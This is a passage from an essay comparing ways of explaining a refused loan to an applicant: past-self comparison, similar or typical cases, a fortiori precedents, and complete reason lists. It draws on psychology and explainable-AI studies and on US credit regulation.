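The psychologist Stuart Albert proposed temporal comparison theory in 1977, as a counterpart to an older theory about how people compare themselves with others. Albert thought that people compare their present and past selves to evaluate and adjust to changes in themselves. *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am* (Morina, 2021) summarises two further claims, that people prefer to compare themselves with their recent past, and that comparison with the past can improve their view of themselves if they used to be worse and damage it if they used to be better.

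In a 2000 paper, Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found that people describing themselves were more likely to use flattering comparisons with their past than comparisons with others. People who wanted to feel better about themselves leaned towards comparison with their own past, while those who wanted to judge themselves accurately leaned towards comparison with others. Jane presumably wants accuracy from her bank, but comparison with her past still suits her, because she wants an accurate account of why her result changed and other people's records can't give her that.

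Self-descriptions may not reflect what people think about during an ordinary day. For *Dare to compare* (2008), Amy Summerville and Neal Roese had participants record their thoughts on palmtop computers when prompted at random moments over two weeks. Comparisons made up 12% of the recorded thoughts. Participants compared themselves equally often with other people, with their own past, with their possible future and with how things might have been.

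For *Adults have rather stable, yet domain-specific tendencies in social and temporal comparisons*, Wrzus, Küchler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 615 adults in Germany and the United States about their appearance, professional success, personal life, extraversion and emotional stability. In all five areas, participants rated comparison with their own past as more useful than comparison with others. For professional success, probably the closest of the five to a loan application, they compared themselves with others more often but still found their own past more useful.

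Six months after the first survey, 301 participants chose between seeing their own earlier personality scores and seeing other participants' scores, and 70.4% chose their own. The choice was real, although none of them had been refused anything. Wrzus and colleagues suspect that many would have liked to see both. People who generally compared themselves with others more often also tended to compare themselves with their past more often (a correlation of 0.82).

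Comparing themselves with their own past may also make people less competitive. In *Better Than My Past Self*, Gürel, Brummelman and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 583 Dutch schoolchildren to five writing exercises. Children in four groups picked something important to them, such as schoolwork or sport. Depending on their group, they wrote about a time when they were better than their peers, were worse than their peers, had improved or had got worse. A control group wrote about something that mattered only to other children. All the children then rated their feelings and goals on four-point scales.

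Children who wrote about being better than their peers felt as proud as children who wrote about improving. The two groups together averaged 3.05 for pride, against 2.59 in the control group. But comparison with peers also slightly increased children's desire to be superior to others. That desire averaged 2.20 after comparison with peers, 2.02 after comparison with the past and 1.90 in the control group, and the gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. Comparison with the past did not make children any keener to improve themselves than comparison with peers did.

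### When other people count for more

People who learn both how they have changed and where they stand among others tend to give more weight to where they stand. In *Self-Evaluative Effects of Temporal and Social Comparison*, Zell and Alicke (2009) gave students five tests of "social sensitivity" over ten weeks and sent them made-up results. Each student's score either rose from 24 to 38 out of 50 or fell from 38 to 24. The average rose or fell with it, so that the student stayed above, at or below average throughout. Other students each saw one student's results and rated that student's performance and ability.

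Standing among others explained about 15% of the variation in ratings, and change over time only about 2%. These figures understate how much change affected the ratings of students who had taken the tests, because they also include ratings by observers, who ignored change almost completely. The students rated themselves 0.8 points higher on an 11-point scale if they were improving than if they were declining. The difference between those above and below average wasn't much bigger, at about 1.1 points.

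A lender is in the observers' position. It wants to know whether Jane will repay. The bank's formula gives two applicants with identical current records the same score, even if one's record has been improving and the other's worsening. A comparison with her past self can explain why Jane's result changed, but it doesn't show her what the bank requires of everyone.

Nico Van Yperen and Pontus Leander found a stronger reliance on comparison with other people in three studies, reported in *The Overpowering Effect of Social Comparison Information* (2014). Participants who received false feedback about their cognitive performance relied mostly on how they compared with others, although in theory people who want to master a task should care mainly about their own progress.

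This may be specific to performance. *Comparing comparisons* (Schlechter, Churbaji and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed seven surveys of 306 to 1,121 people each, covering comparisons of appearance or well-being. Unfavourable comparisons with others and with past or future selves were both associated with worse mental health, and there was only a weak trend towards a stronger association for comparisons with others. That trend is doubtful because the questions about past and future selves formed a less reliable scale, which tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

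### Did the person change, or did the model?

The bank can't make a past-self comparison for first-time applicants or for people it has always refused, which weakens the claim that one's own past is the fairest standard. If the bank also treated someone unfairly last time, the comparison can't reveal the unfairness.

When there is an earlier decision, both records have to measure the same things. If the bank now counts student loans as debt and didn't two years ago, Jane's recorded debt could double without her borrowing anything. Even when the measures match, the bank's rule may have changed. Running each record through the other year's model has four possible results, which the table illustrates with different approval thresholds, keeping Jane's old score at 45 and her present one at 17.

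| Threshold then | Threshold now | Old record under today's rule | Present record under the old rule | What explains the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Approve | Refuse | The change in Jane |
| 15 | 50 | Refuse | Approve | The change in the bank's rule |
| 15 | 30 | Approve | Approve | Both changes together; neither was enough alone |
| 30 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse | Either change would have been enough |

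Comparing Jane with her past self fully explains the decision only in the first row. In the second, the bank would still refuse her even if she completely restored her old record.

The formula can change as well as the threshold. *Delta-Audit* (2025) isolates this kind of change by explaining the same record under two versions of a model and subtracting one explanation from the other:

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x)$$

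Here $\phi_A(x)$ and $\phi_B(x)$ list how much each feature of record $x$ contributes under the old and new versions. Suppose the bank used to subtract Jane's debt from her score once and now subtracts it twice. Her present debt of 12 lowers her score by 12 points under the old version and by 24 under the new one. The difference is −12 for debt and zero for every other feature, and it comes entirely from the bank's change, not from anything Jane did.

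Even a small change to a model can make earlier advice wrong. *ReasonX* (2026) simulates retraining by splitting a standard income dataset in half and training a simple decision tree on each half. For one person's record, the first tree would have changed its prediction if the person's capital gains had been just above 5,095.5, but the second tree required more than 5,119. Someone who reached 5,100 on the first tree's advice would not have changed the second tree's prediction.

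This matters for Jane because she may treat her old record as a target, and she would need four more years to get back to five years in a job. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows, in theory and in experiments, that recommendations for reversing a decision can stop working as time passes. A past approval is an even weaker guide, since it only shows what was once enough.

### Dividing the change among several features

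Over two years, Jane's income, debt and job all changed. Dividing up her lost points is easy because the bank's formula adds the three features together, but it gets harder if features interact. Suppose the bank also takes off 10 points from anyone with debt above 10 and less than two years in the job. Jane now scores 7, which is 38 less than before. If we change her debt first and then her job, she loses 12 points for the debt and 22 for the job. In the opposite order, she loses 12 for the job and 22 for the debt.

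*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) deals with this problem for refused credit applications. It divides the gap between two scores with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For a past-self comparison, $K$ is the set of features and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have their present values and the rest have their past values. The formula averages the effect of changing feature $k$ over every order in which the changes could happen. It assigns 17 of Jane's lost points to her debt, 17 to her job and 4 to her income. The formula divides the interaction consistently, but no fact about Jane's life makes an equal split the correct one.

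The bank also has to choose which of Jane's past records to use. Suppose it also approved her four years ago, when she had an income of 33, a debt of 3 and three years in the job, and scored 36. Compared with that record, her debt lowers her score by 18 points and her time in the job lowers it by 6, while her income raises it by 5. Compared with her record from two years ago, her debt and time in the job lower her score equally, and her income lowers it too.

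*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) measures how much it can matter which other people an applicant is compared with. In simulated refusals, switching the comparison to approved applicants whom the model treated as more similar changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the true risk model with one fitted to data changed it for only about 7%. Albert's idea that people prefer the near past suggests using the applicant's most recent approval, but the bank should at least give the date of that approval.

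### Recent work on changing scores

Researchers have only partly adapted explanations to scores that change. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) points out that current methods focus on fixed data and models, with much less attention to explaining how and why changes happen. Some work tracks changes in the model instead of the person. For example, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compares which features drive credit predictions from year to year, to distinguish sensible adaptation to new borrowers from unwanted instability. A bank could use this method to find out when past-self comparisons have become risky, but it wouldn't explain Jane's own result.

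Past-self comparisons suit health predictions because doctors update these predictions as new measurements arrive. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) explains predictions of how long patients will survive. The method treats a patient's whole series of readings for one measurement, such as a liver protein, as a single feature and calculates its Shapley value. It then splits the most influential series into shorter periods to find when the readings mattered. This took 41–80% less computing time than an earlier method, which makes it more practical to repeat the explanation at every visit.

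Nguyen and Guilloux measure each feature's contribution relative to an average prediction, rather than the patient's previous one. A patient whose outlook has worsened since March would learn which readings matter now, but would still have to work out what had changed. They tested the method on simulated data and the records of two groups of patients, but did not ask patients whether the explanations helped.

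*Shapley in Context* (2026) comes closer to a past-self comparison, though of financial risk disclosures rather than people. It uses an earlier disclosure as the baseline and asks ChatGPT how much riskier the new one is. Scoring the two documents separately worked less well, because the model tended to give everything a high score, which made the change easy to miss.

### Reading about one's own decline

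Comparing a refused applicant with their past self always shows a change for the worse, because the bank approved their earlier record. The pride that Gürel and colleagues found came from improvement, so the result that applies to Jane is the one for children who wrote about doing worse. Their pride averaged 2.20, compared with 2.59 in the control group, and their shame averaged 1.74, compared with 1.57. It made no difference whether they had compared themselves with their peers or with their own past. These results give no sign that a past-self comparison makes a refusal gentler. An applicant whom the bank refused last time and approves now would see an improvement, but people who get what they want may have less need of an explanation.

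Albert expected that a decline could also prompt people to try to recover. The children who wrote about doing worse were no less keen to improve than those who wrote about doing better, so the shame did not seem to discourage them. Zell and Alicke's students coped differently. They gave themselves credit for improving, but when their scores fell, their self-ratings were about the same as those of the observers, who ignored the trend.

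Jane may also disagree with the bank about her past. Wilson argues in *How do people's perceptions of their former selves affect their current self-appraisals?* that people often subtly alter their view of the past to flatter their present selves. If Jane remembers being worse off two years ago than she was, the bank's figures will contradict her sense of progress. That might correct her mistake or make her distrust the letter.

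A decline is probably easiest to accept when the person can do something about it, as Jane can by paying down her debt. But a patient can't get younger, and a health-risk model that counts age may give a worse result each year even if nothing else changes. Wrzus and colleagues cite research in which older adults thinking about their health or ageing compared themselves with people worse off more often than with their own past.

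## The case for comparison with similar or typical people

Jane's past record shows how she has changed, but not how she compares with the bank's other applicants. If she has never seen anyone else's application, a debt of 12 means little to her, and a similar person's file would give her something to compare it with. Some of Ahn and colleagues' participants favoured comparison with typical or similar people. However, case-based explanations ranked low on average, and other participants complained that comparing people overlooks their personal circumstances.

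### Looking for someone similar

In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) summarizes the theory as holding that people prefer an objective standard and compare themselves with others when they have none. They then look for someone similar, because this allows a more precise and stable evaluation than comparison with someone very different. For example, a weekend runner can judge her ability better by racing someone who trains as much as she does than by racing an Olympic champion.

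This describes Jane's position well as long as the bank keeps its formula secret. She can't check whether her record is good enough, so the next best evidence is what happened to people like her. If the bank told her how it counts points and that approval starts at 30, she would have an objective standard and, on Festinger's account, less need to hear about anyone else.

How the other person is similar also matters. Festinger originally meant someone similar in the ability or opinion being compared, which for Jane would be an applicant with about 17 points. In 1977, George Goethals and John Darley suggested that people sometimes prefer someone who is similar in related attributes. Jane might want to hear about people of her age in her line of work, even if their scores are far from hers. The bank can only search by the attributes in its files, so it may choose someone whom Jane doesn't consider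 similar.

Festinger's theory is about how people judge themselves. Jane may be curious about how she compares with others but still not accept another person's refusal as a reason for hers.

### Systems that decide by precedent

Some automated systems reach their decisions by comparing people. In case-based reasoning, a system solves a new problem by adapting solutions that worked for similar problems in the past. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, describe a simple version that measures the similarity between a past case $X$ and a new case $Q$ as

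$$\text{Sim}(X,Q)=\frac{\sum_{a} w_a\left(1-\dfrac{|X_a-Q_a|}{\text{range}_a}\right)}{\sum_{a} w_a}$$

Here $X_a$ and $Q_a$ are the two cases' values for feature $a$, $w_a$ is the feature's weight, and $\text{range}_a$ is its range. Brughmans and colleagues also divide by the range. The system retrieves the most similar cases, and each counts as a vote for its own outcome, weighted by its similarity.

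Suppose a second bank decides this way, with equal weights and ranges of 100 for income, 40 for debt and 20 for years in the job. Its three closest files to Jane's are a refused applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one year in the job (similarity 0.99), a refused applicant with 35, 14 and two years (0.96), and an approved applicant with 40, 6 and one year (0.94). The similarities add up to 1.95 for refusal and 0.94 for approval, so the bank refuses Jane. If she asks why, it can show her the three files it based the decision on. Jane's own bank uses a formula, so a similar case can illustrate its decision but was not used to make it.

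Nugent and Cunningham (2005) argue in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* that past cases are good explanations of a system's decisions, even when the system doesn't reason from cases. Past cases are facts, so a suspicious user has less to dispute than with an abstract rule. Cases also take the same form however complicated the system is, and people in some fields readily explain things by analogy.

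To find a suitable case for an opaque system, Nugent and Cunningham make many small changes to the person's record and see how the prediction changes. They fit a simple model to the results and use it to decide how much weight each feature should have in the search. At Jane's bank, this would show that debt matters twice as much as the same amount of income, so a close match on debt would count for more.

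However, a case on its own doesn't show which of its features support the prediction. Nugent and Cunningham credit this objection to David McSherry, who warned that some features of a similar case may be evidence against the prediction. For example, a system might explain its prediction that a driver is over the alcohol limit by citing another driver who was over the limit after a full meal. Someone who didn't know that food lowers blood alcohol could conclude that eating raises it.

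### Cases against rules

In 2003, Pádraig Cunningham, Dónal Doyle and John Loughrey tested whether people find similar cases convincing as explanations. Their system predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the drink-driving limit, using information such as how long they had stayed and how much they had drunk. The 37 participants saw predictions with a similar case, with a rule or with no explanation, and rated how convincing each was. Ratings were significantly higher with a similar case than with a rule.

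Gates and Leake (2021), in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, believe this 2003 study was the first of its kind, and few followed. Only five of the sixteen projects in their survey had tested explanations on people, two of them with fewer than about a dozen participants. The 2003 result is also narrow. Most people know roughly how alcohol affects people, so they can judge whether two drinkers are alike, but few know credit scoring that well. The experiment compared cases with rules, not with counterfactual explanations or a person's own past.

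Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, returned to the drink-driving data to find out how best to present a case. They recruited 110 people and analysed the 89 who completed all twelve trials correctly. In each trial, participants entered the details of someone's pub visit, saw the system's prediction and received one of four explanations:

- the most similar past case
- the same case with a table of similarities and differences
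- the same case with those similarities and differences in a short text
- the same case with the most similar case that had the opposite result

Participants rated on five-point scales whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. All four versions of the explanation scored reasonably well, but adding the opposite case lowered the ratings. The version with the table scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the version with the opposite case on all three questions, and the similar case alone scored about 0.3 points higher on convincingness and trust. The three versions without an opposite case did not differ significantly, so participants apparently didn't need help to see the similarities.

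This may be weaker evidence against opposite-outcome comparisons than it seems, because about half of the system's predictions in the experiment were wrong and participants weren't told which. A similar drinker with the opposite result gives people a reason to doubt the prediction, and doubt was often justified. In a 2006 study by Doyle, Cunningham and Paul Walsh, opposite cases had little effect overall but were useful when participants thought the system's recommendation was incorrect. Gates and colleagues' participants were also unusual in that 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

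In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people play loan officers and decide on eight applications with different kinds of AI help, including similar examples, rules and counterfactuals. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but their decisions were more accurate overall with them. An explanation that people find easy is therefore not always the one that helps them most, and loan officers may need different help from applicants.

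### When a less similar case is more convincing

Suppose the refused applicant most similar to Jane had an income of 37, a debt of 12 and one year in the job. Jane could reply that she earns more than this person and deserves a different answer. The bank would do better to cite a refused applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 7 and one year in the job. This applicant is less similar to Jane, but has a higher income, less debt and the same time in the job, and scores 29. If the bank refused that applicant, it had to refuse Jane, who scores 17.

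A comparison with a similar person can be an *a fortiori* argument, one that applies "with even greater force" to the case in question. Cummins and Bridge give the example of someone trying to convince a friend that he has drunk too much to drive. She could mention a person of the same sex and weight who had eaten as little and drunk less, but was still over the limit.

In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) turned this idea into a search for cases between the person and the decision boundary, the line that separates one outcome from the other. An expert has to specify, for each feature and each outcome, how useful a difference in either direction would be. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred the resulting cases to the most similar ones in eight out of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the most similar case was identical to the one being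 explained.

Cummins and Bridge wanted to avoid specifying all those preferences. Their simplest method finds the case nearest to the person's across the decision boundary, then picks the case most similar to that one on the person's own side. The approved applicant nearest to Jane has a debt of 6, so the method would pick the refused applicant who has a debt of 7 and is otherwise identical.

They asked 30 staff and students in their department to choose between cases that different methods had selected. The simplest automatic method beat the expert-designed one by 27 to 2, with one person undecided. More than half had already heard about the idea behind the research, but the 14 who hadn't preferred the automatic method by 13 to 1. However, all the methods were designed to select a fortiori cases, so the experiment can't show whether people prefer these to the most similar case.

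The 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues is less encouraging. Gates and colleagues report that its participants favoured a fortiori cases for decisions about hospital treatment of bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for drink-driving or in a third field. Doyle's team suspected that bronchiolitis differed because its complexity makes it harder to see which decision each feature supports. Since drink-driving is the standard example of an a fortiori argument, the lack of a preference there is a problem for the general claim.

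Good a fortiori cases may also be hard to find. A refused applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 14 and two years in the job scores 28, but Jane could blame the refusal on that applicant's higher debt. Cummins and Bridge note that such mismatches become more likely as the number of features grows. The bank could leave out the features that weaken the comparison, but applicants might then suspect it of hiding something. Cases near the boundary are also more likely to contain errors, and citing one clear-cut precedent can hide how close a decision was.

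An a fortiori case is meant to convince people that the decision was right, which is desirable only if it was right. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) concludes that examples and rules both often make people rely more on an AI system's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

### One person, a typical person or a percentage

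The evidence so far concerns comparisons with individual cases, but the bank could also describe its typical approved applicant or give Jane a statistic, such as "We refuse 90% of applicants who have a debt above 10 and less than two years in their job."

A similar applicant who was refused could be an exception. Jane can learn from the percentage how common the result is, but not why the other 10% got their loans or whether she should have got one too. The typical approved applicant gives her a rough idea of what succeeds, but not the minimum she needs for approval.

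Evidence for one of these comparisons doesn't automatically support the others. Festinger's argument depends on similarity, so it supports comparing Jane with a similar applicant but gives little reason to compare her with a typical one who earns far more. When Zell and Alicke's students compared themselves with the average, they were reacting to a statistic rather than to a particular person.

The best evidence for typical examples comes from *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019), which studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network tries to guess what it is. The explanations used drawings from the network's training data. "Normative" explanations showed typical examples of what the user had been trying to draw, while "comparative" ones showed examples from rival categories.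 If the network failed to recognise someone's cat, for instance, the user might see typical cats or the dogs and rabbits their drawing resembled.

When the network failed, users who saw typical examples felt they understood it better and thought it more capable. Examples from rival categories didn't always improve users' opinions, and Cai and colleagues suggest this is because the examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. In Gates and colleagues' experiment, too, examples from the other side of a decision made the system look less impressive, which isn't necessarily a fault in an explanation.

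Users reported how well they felt they understood the network, which may differ from how well they actually understood it. Drawings also suit this kind of explanation because anyone can see from typical drawings of cats that their own has no whiskers. Jane can see that the typical approved applicant has a higher income, less debt and more years in the job, but not how much each difference matters.

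### Adjusting an example step by step

Estate agents value a house by finding similar houses that sold recently, known as "comparables", and adjusting each price for the differences. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI explanations in *Comparables XAI*. They argue that an unadjusted example misleads when it differs from the case in question in many ways or by large amounts, because the reader has to guess how each difference affects the result.

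In one example, the house being valued has a living area of 910 square feet, and a similar house sold for about $600,000. The explanation changes one attribute of the sold house at a time until it matches the one being valued.

| Change to the sold house | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $600,000 |
| Living area: 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition: 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
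| Distance to downtown: 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second house sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after similar adjustments. Averaging the two adjusted prices, with slightly more weight on the more similar house, gives an estimate of $620,200. Without the adjustments, the average would have been about $659,400. Showing the steps also lets the reader question them. It seems odd that moving a house a twentieth of a mile should add $44,800, and a reader couldn't have spotted this from the sale prices alone.

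Estate agents often adjust by a fixed amount per square foot or mile, but an AI model may not treat every square foot alike. An extra 500 square feet could matter more in a small house than in a mansion. Zhang and colleagues therefore create a path of hypothetical houses between the sold house and the one to be valued, and use the AI model's predictions to work out the adjustment at each step. The program chooses the path by minimising

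$$L = \sum_{k \in \{F,\,S,\,D,\,M,\,E\}} \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_k$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_F$ penalises departures from the AI model's predictions. The others penalise changing too much at once ($\mathcal{L}_S$), changing the same attribute repeatedly ($\mathcal{L}_D$), reversing direction ($\mathcal{L}_M$) and taking steps of uneven size ($\mathcal{L}_E$). Each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its penalty. Putting more weight on simplicity made the explanations less faithful to the model.

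Zhang and colleagues compared this stepwise method with three others: examples alone, examples with a single linear formula fitted to them, and examples with ordinary linear adjustments. In computer tests on house prices, salaries and energy use, the stepwise method came closest to both the true values and the AI model's predictions. All the methods did worse when the examples were less similar to the case in question.

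Next, 25 students thought aloud while using the explanations. When shown only examples, students often relied on the one or two closest and ignored the rest. Some found the linear formula too abstract. Students trusted the linear adjustments more than the prices alone, but some wondered where the numbers came from. The stepwise version showed where they came from, though several students found it overwhelming and usually kept the details hidden once a few practice cases had convinced them.

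In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries, each using one of the four methods. They gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. People given stepwise adjustments made smaller errors than the others and gave narrower ranges. The linear formula and the linear adjustments were no better than examples alone. Errors fell when people saw two examples instead of one, but rose again when they saw four instead of three.

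Even so, participants didn't rate the stepwise method as significantly more helpful or easier to use. Everyone in the experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether examples work better than other kinds of explanation. But it does suggest that an example alone leaves out information people need, even when they are happy with it.

Five property professionals also reviewed the method. They liked changing one attribute at a time, which matched how they worked, and some welcomed the hypothetical houses as extra reference points. One objected that these houses have no real market price, so each further adjustment could add uncertainty.

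The participants were estimating amounts, while Jane has received a yes-or-no decision. A bank could still show her how the approved applicant's record differs from hers by changing one value at a time. If it lowers the income from 40 to 38 first, the score drops from 31 to 29 and the application is no longer approved, so income seems to be the reason. If it raises the debt from 6 to 12 first, the score drops to 19 and debt seems to be the reason. The explanation would have to show the score at every step, because otherwise what Jane blames would depend on the order of the changes.

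## The case for giving every reason and no comparison

When the bank chooses an applicant to compare Jane with, it also chooses which reasons for its decision she sees. A complete explanation removes that choice, which matters if she doesn't trust the bank. She may also feel that the bank owes her all its reasons because the decision is about her, much as a defendant expects to hear the whole case against him. Ahn and colleagues' participants ranked complete explanations best on average, though not for the refused loan.

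### Temple, Lipton and the meaning of "rather than"

In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that the contrastive and plain readings of a "why" question should be equivalent. As Miller explains the reasoning, someone who asks "Why P rather than Q?" assumes that P is true and Q is not, and doesn't need to hear why they can't both be true. That leaves "P and not Q" to explain, which is an ordinary fact. So if Jane asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, she is asking why it refused her and did not approve her. Since the bank can only do one or the other, "did not approve her" adds nothing, and the answer is everything that produced the refusal.

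Lipton replied that this requires far more than the questioner wants. To explain why Hesslow's barn burned down and did not stay standing, we would have to mention the oxygen as well as the cigarette. He also argued that an answer can explain one contrast but not another. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs unusually well. The altitude explains why he won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he won rather than Williams, another high-altitude specialist. If it were enough to explain Johnson's win and add that nobody else could then have won, the same explanation would work for both rivals.

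A contrastive question can be easier to answer than the plain one. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, quotes Lipton's example of an evening when he saw the play *Jumpers* while *Candide* was on elsewhere. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. If explaining the contrast required explaining why he saw *Jumpers* in the first place, his taste couldn't explain the contrast.

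Gijsbers thinks Temple's side can answer this by treating a contrastive explanation as a fragment of a full one. The full explanation cites everything that made a difference to the result, while the contrastive one cites only the part that separates the result from one alternative. Such a fragment may tell us very little. In Gijsbers's example, a man who is asked why he keeps sticking a knife in his hand answers that putting his hand in a fire would hurt even more.

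If this is right, a complete explanation should contain the answers to all of Jane's "rather than" questions about herself. With the formula and the threshold, she can work out every change that would have got her the loan, but not why her colleague got one, because that depends on the colleague's record. Gijsbers sets aside comparisons between two people as a different kind of question, so his account doesn't cover them.

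He also argues that nobody can give a full explanation, because it would have to include the event's entire causal history. The bank's list gives its formula but not why the bank counts debt twice or why Jane borrowed the money. A "complete" explanation covers only how the system got from her record to the result, but the bank can provide that for a model this simple.

Lipton better explains what "rather than" means in ordinary English, but neither philosopher was studying what people want to hear. Jane's letter is for someone who hasn't said which contrast she has in mind, and a full list of reasons covers more of the possibilities than any one contrast does.

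### Reasons that a comparison drops

A comparison with another applicant can hide an error in any feature the two share, just as a single counterfactual can hide one in any feature it doesn't mention. If Jane has been in her job for six years but the bank has recorded one, a comparison with the approved stranger, who also had one year, would not show the mistake. A complete list of factors with her recorded values would let her spot it. The list would also show any factor she thinks the bank shouldn't use, even if she and the stranger had the same value for it.

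A single contrast may also narrow what people notice. Someone who asks why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake looks for differences between people and ignores differences between foods. In a study by Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, 340 adults needed to find several patterns to make the best predictions. Committing to one contrast made the other patterns harder to find. The participants were looking for explanations themselves, though, and people who receive one in a letter may react differently.

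Contrasts can also teach people more. In an experiment with 628 participants, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did. The contrastive explanations compared the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made, so they addressed a likely gap in that person's knowledge. To do the same for Jane, her bank would have to guess what she doesn't know.

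Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, refused applicants in the United States have a right to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, but not to a full list of reasons or a comparison. A lender can't just tell them that they missed the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders may name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. Jane's letter could therefore give "length of employment" as a reason without revealing that the bank had recorded it as one year.

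The commentary also suggests ways to select the reasons by comparison. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose people who just passed at Jane's bank average an income of 45, a debt of 9 and two years in the job, while all applicants average 42, 7 and five years. Jane is furthest behind the first group on income (7 points) and furthest behind the second on time in the job (12 points). The main reason in her letter would therefore depend on which group the bank had compared her with, even though the letter would make no comparison.

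A complete list avoids this problem if the formula just adds up points, as Jane's does. For more complicated models, methods such as the Shapley value measure each factor's contribution against a baseline, often the average applicant, so the explanation still relies on a comparison.

### What produced the result and what would have prevented it

People testing an idea tend to check cases where they expect something to happen, rather than cases where they expect it not to. Psychologists call this the positive test strategy. Someone who suspects that ice shatters on hard surfaces will drop more ice on hard surfaces. *Search for Invariance* argues that this habit helps people learn about causes, because most causes don't work every time and repetition shows how reliable they are.

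Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, apply the positive test strategy to explanations. They expected people generally to prefer a list of factors, which describes what produced a decision, to a counterfactual, which describes when the decision would not have happened. But they recognised that refusals are different, because the counterfactual to a refusal describes an approval, the positive event that Jane cares about. Consistent with this, participants preferred ranked factors to counterfactuals for approved loans but had no clear preference for refused ones. The positive test strategy is therefore a poor argument for sending Jane a list. It also describes how people test ideas, which may not predict what they like to read.

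Another finding gives some support for listing the reasons even when explaining a refusal. Hoerl, McCormack and Beck describe research in which adults read about events that ended badly and suggested how things could have gone differently. The adults changed events that they would not normally call the causes. So Jane may accept that an income of 51 would have got her the loan and still believe that the bank refused her because of her debt.

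### Full explanations against shorter ones

Researchers have compared fuller explanations with shorter or contrastive ones in studies of robots and software agents. None of these studies involved decisions about the participants, and "full" meant something different in each.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, ran the most direct test. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using representations of beliefs, desires and intentions, which can also be given as reasons. A contrastive explanation includes only the reasons that separate the action from an alternative. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation contains six reasons, but only two explain why it didn't fetch a colleague's card: its own card was available, and it preferred to use it. In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated agent designs,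 the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation exceeded ten reasons.

Winikoff received 161 survey responses and analysed 104 after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, they compared the two explanations for each scenario.

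| Action | Reasons in the contrastive explanation | Some of what only the full explanation included | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | It had not collected them yet | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make pancakes | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready | Full |
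| Drone moved towards a charging station | It was not there yet | Its battery was low | Full |
| Drone handed over supplies | It had reached the responder with undelivered supplies | Its battery was not low | No clear preference |
| Drone moved towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not there yet | The supplies were still undelivered | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that the spatula explanation failed because it addressed why the robot didn't toss the pancake, which participants weren't asking. It therefore didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. The contrastive explanation for the trip to the charging station has a similar fault, since it omits the low battery. But in the first two scenarios, the full explanation mostly added goals that anyone could guess. Participants may have preferred whichever explanation gave the main reason without much padding.

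Before comparing the two kinds of explanation, each participant had seen only full explanations, only contrastive ones or none. Median trust was lower with full explanations than with contrastive ones, at 3.0 versus 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.17 versus 3.67 for the drone. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Yet these were the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation, so people may prefer full explanations without being reassured by them.

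Two older studies also found a taste for more information. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people routes that a robot had planned across a grid. Their full explanation described every move but gave no reasons. A selective version covered only critical positions, where the choice of move makes a large enough difference. Formally, a position $s$ is critical if

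$$\max_a \omega(s,a) - \min_a \omega(s,a) > \alpha$$

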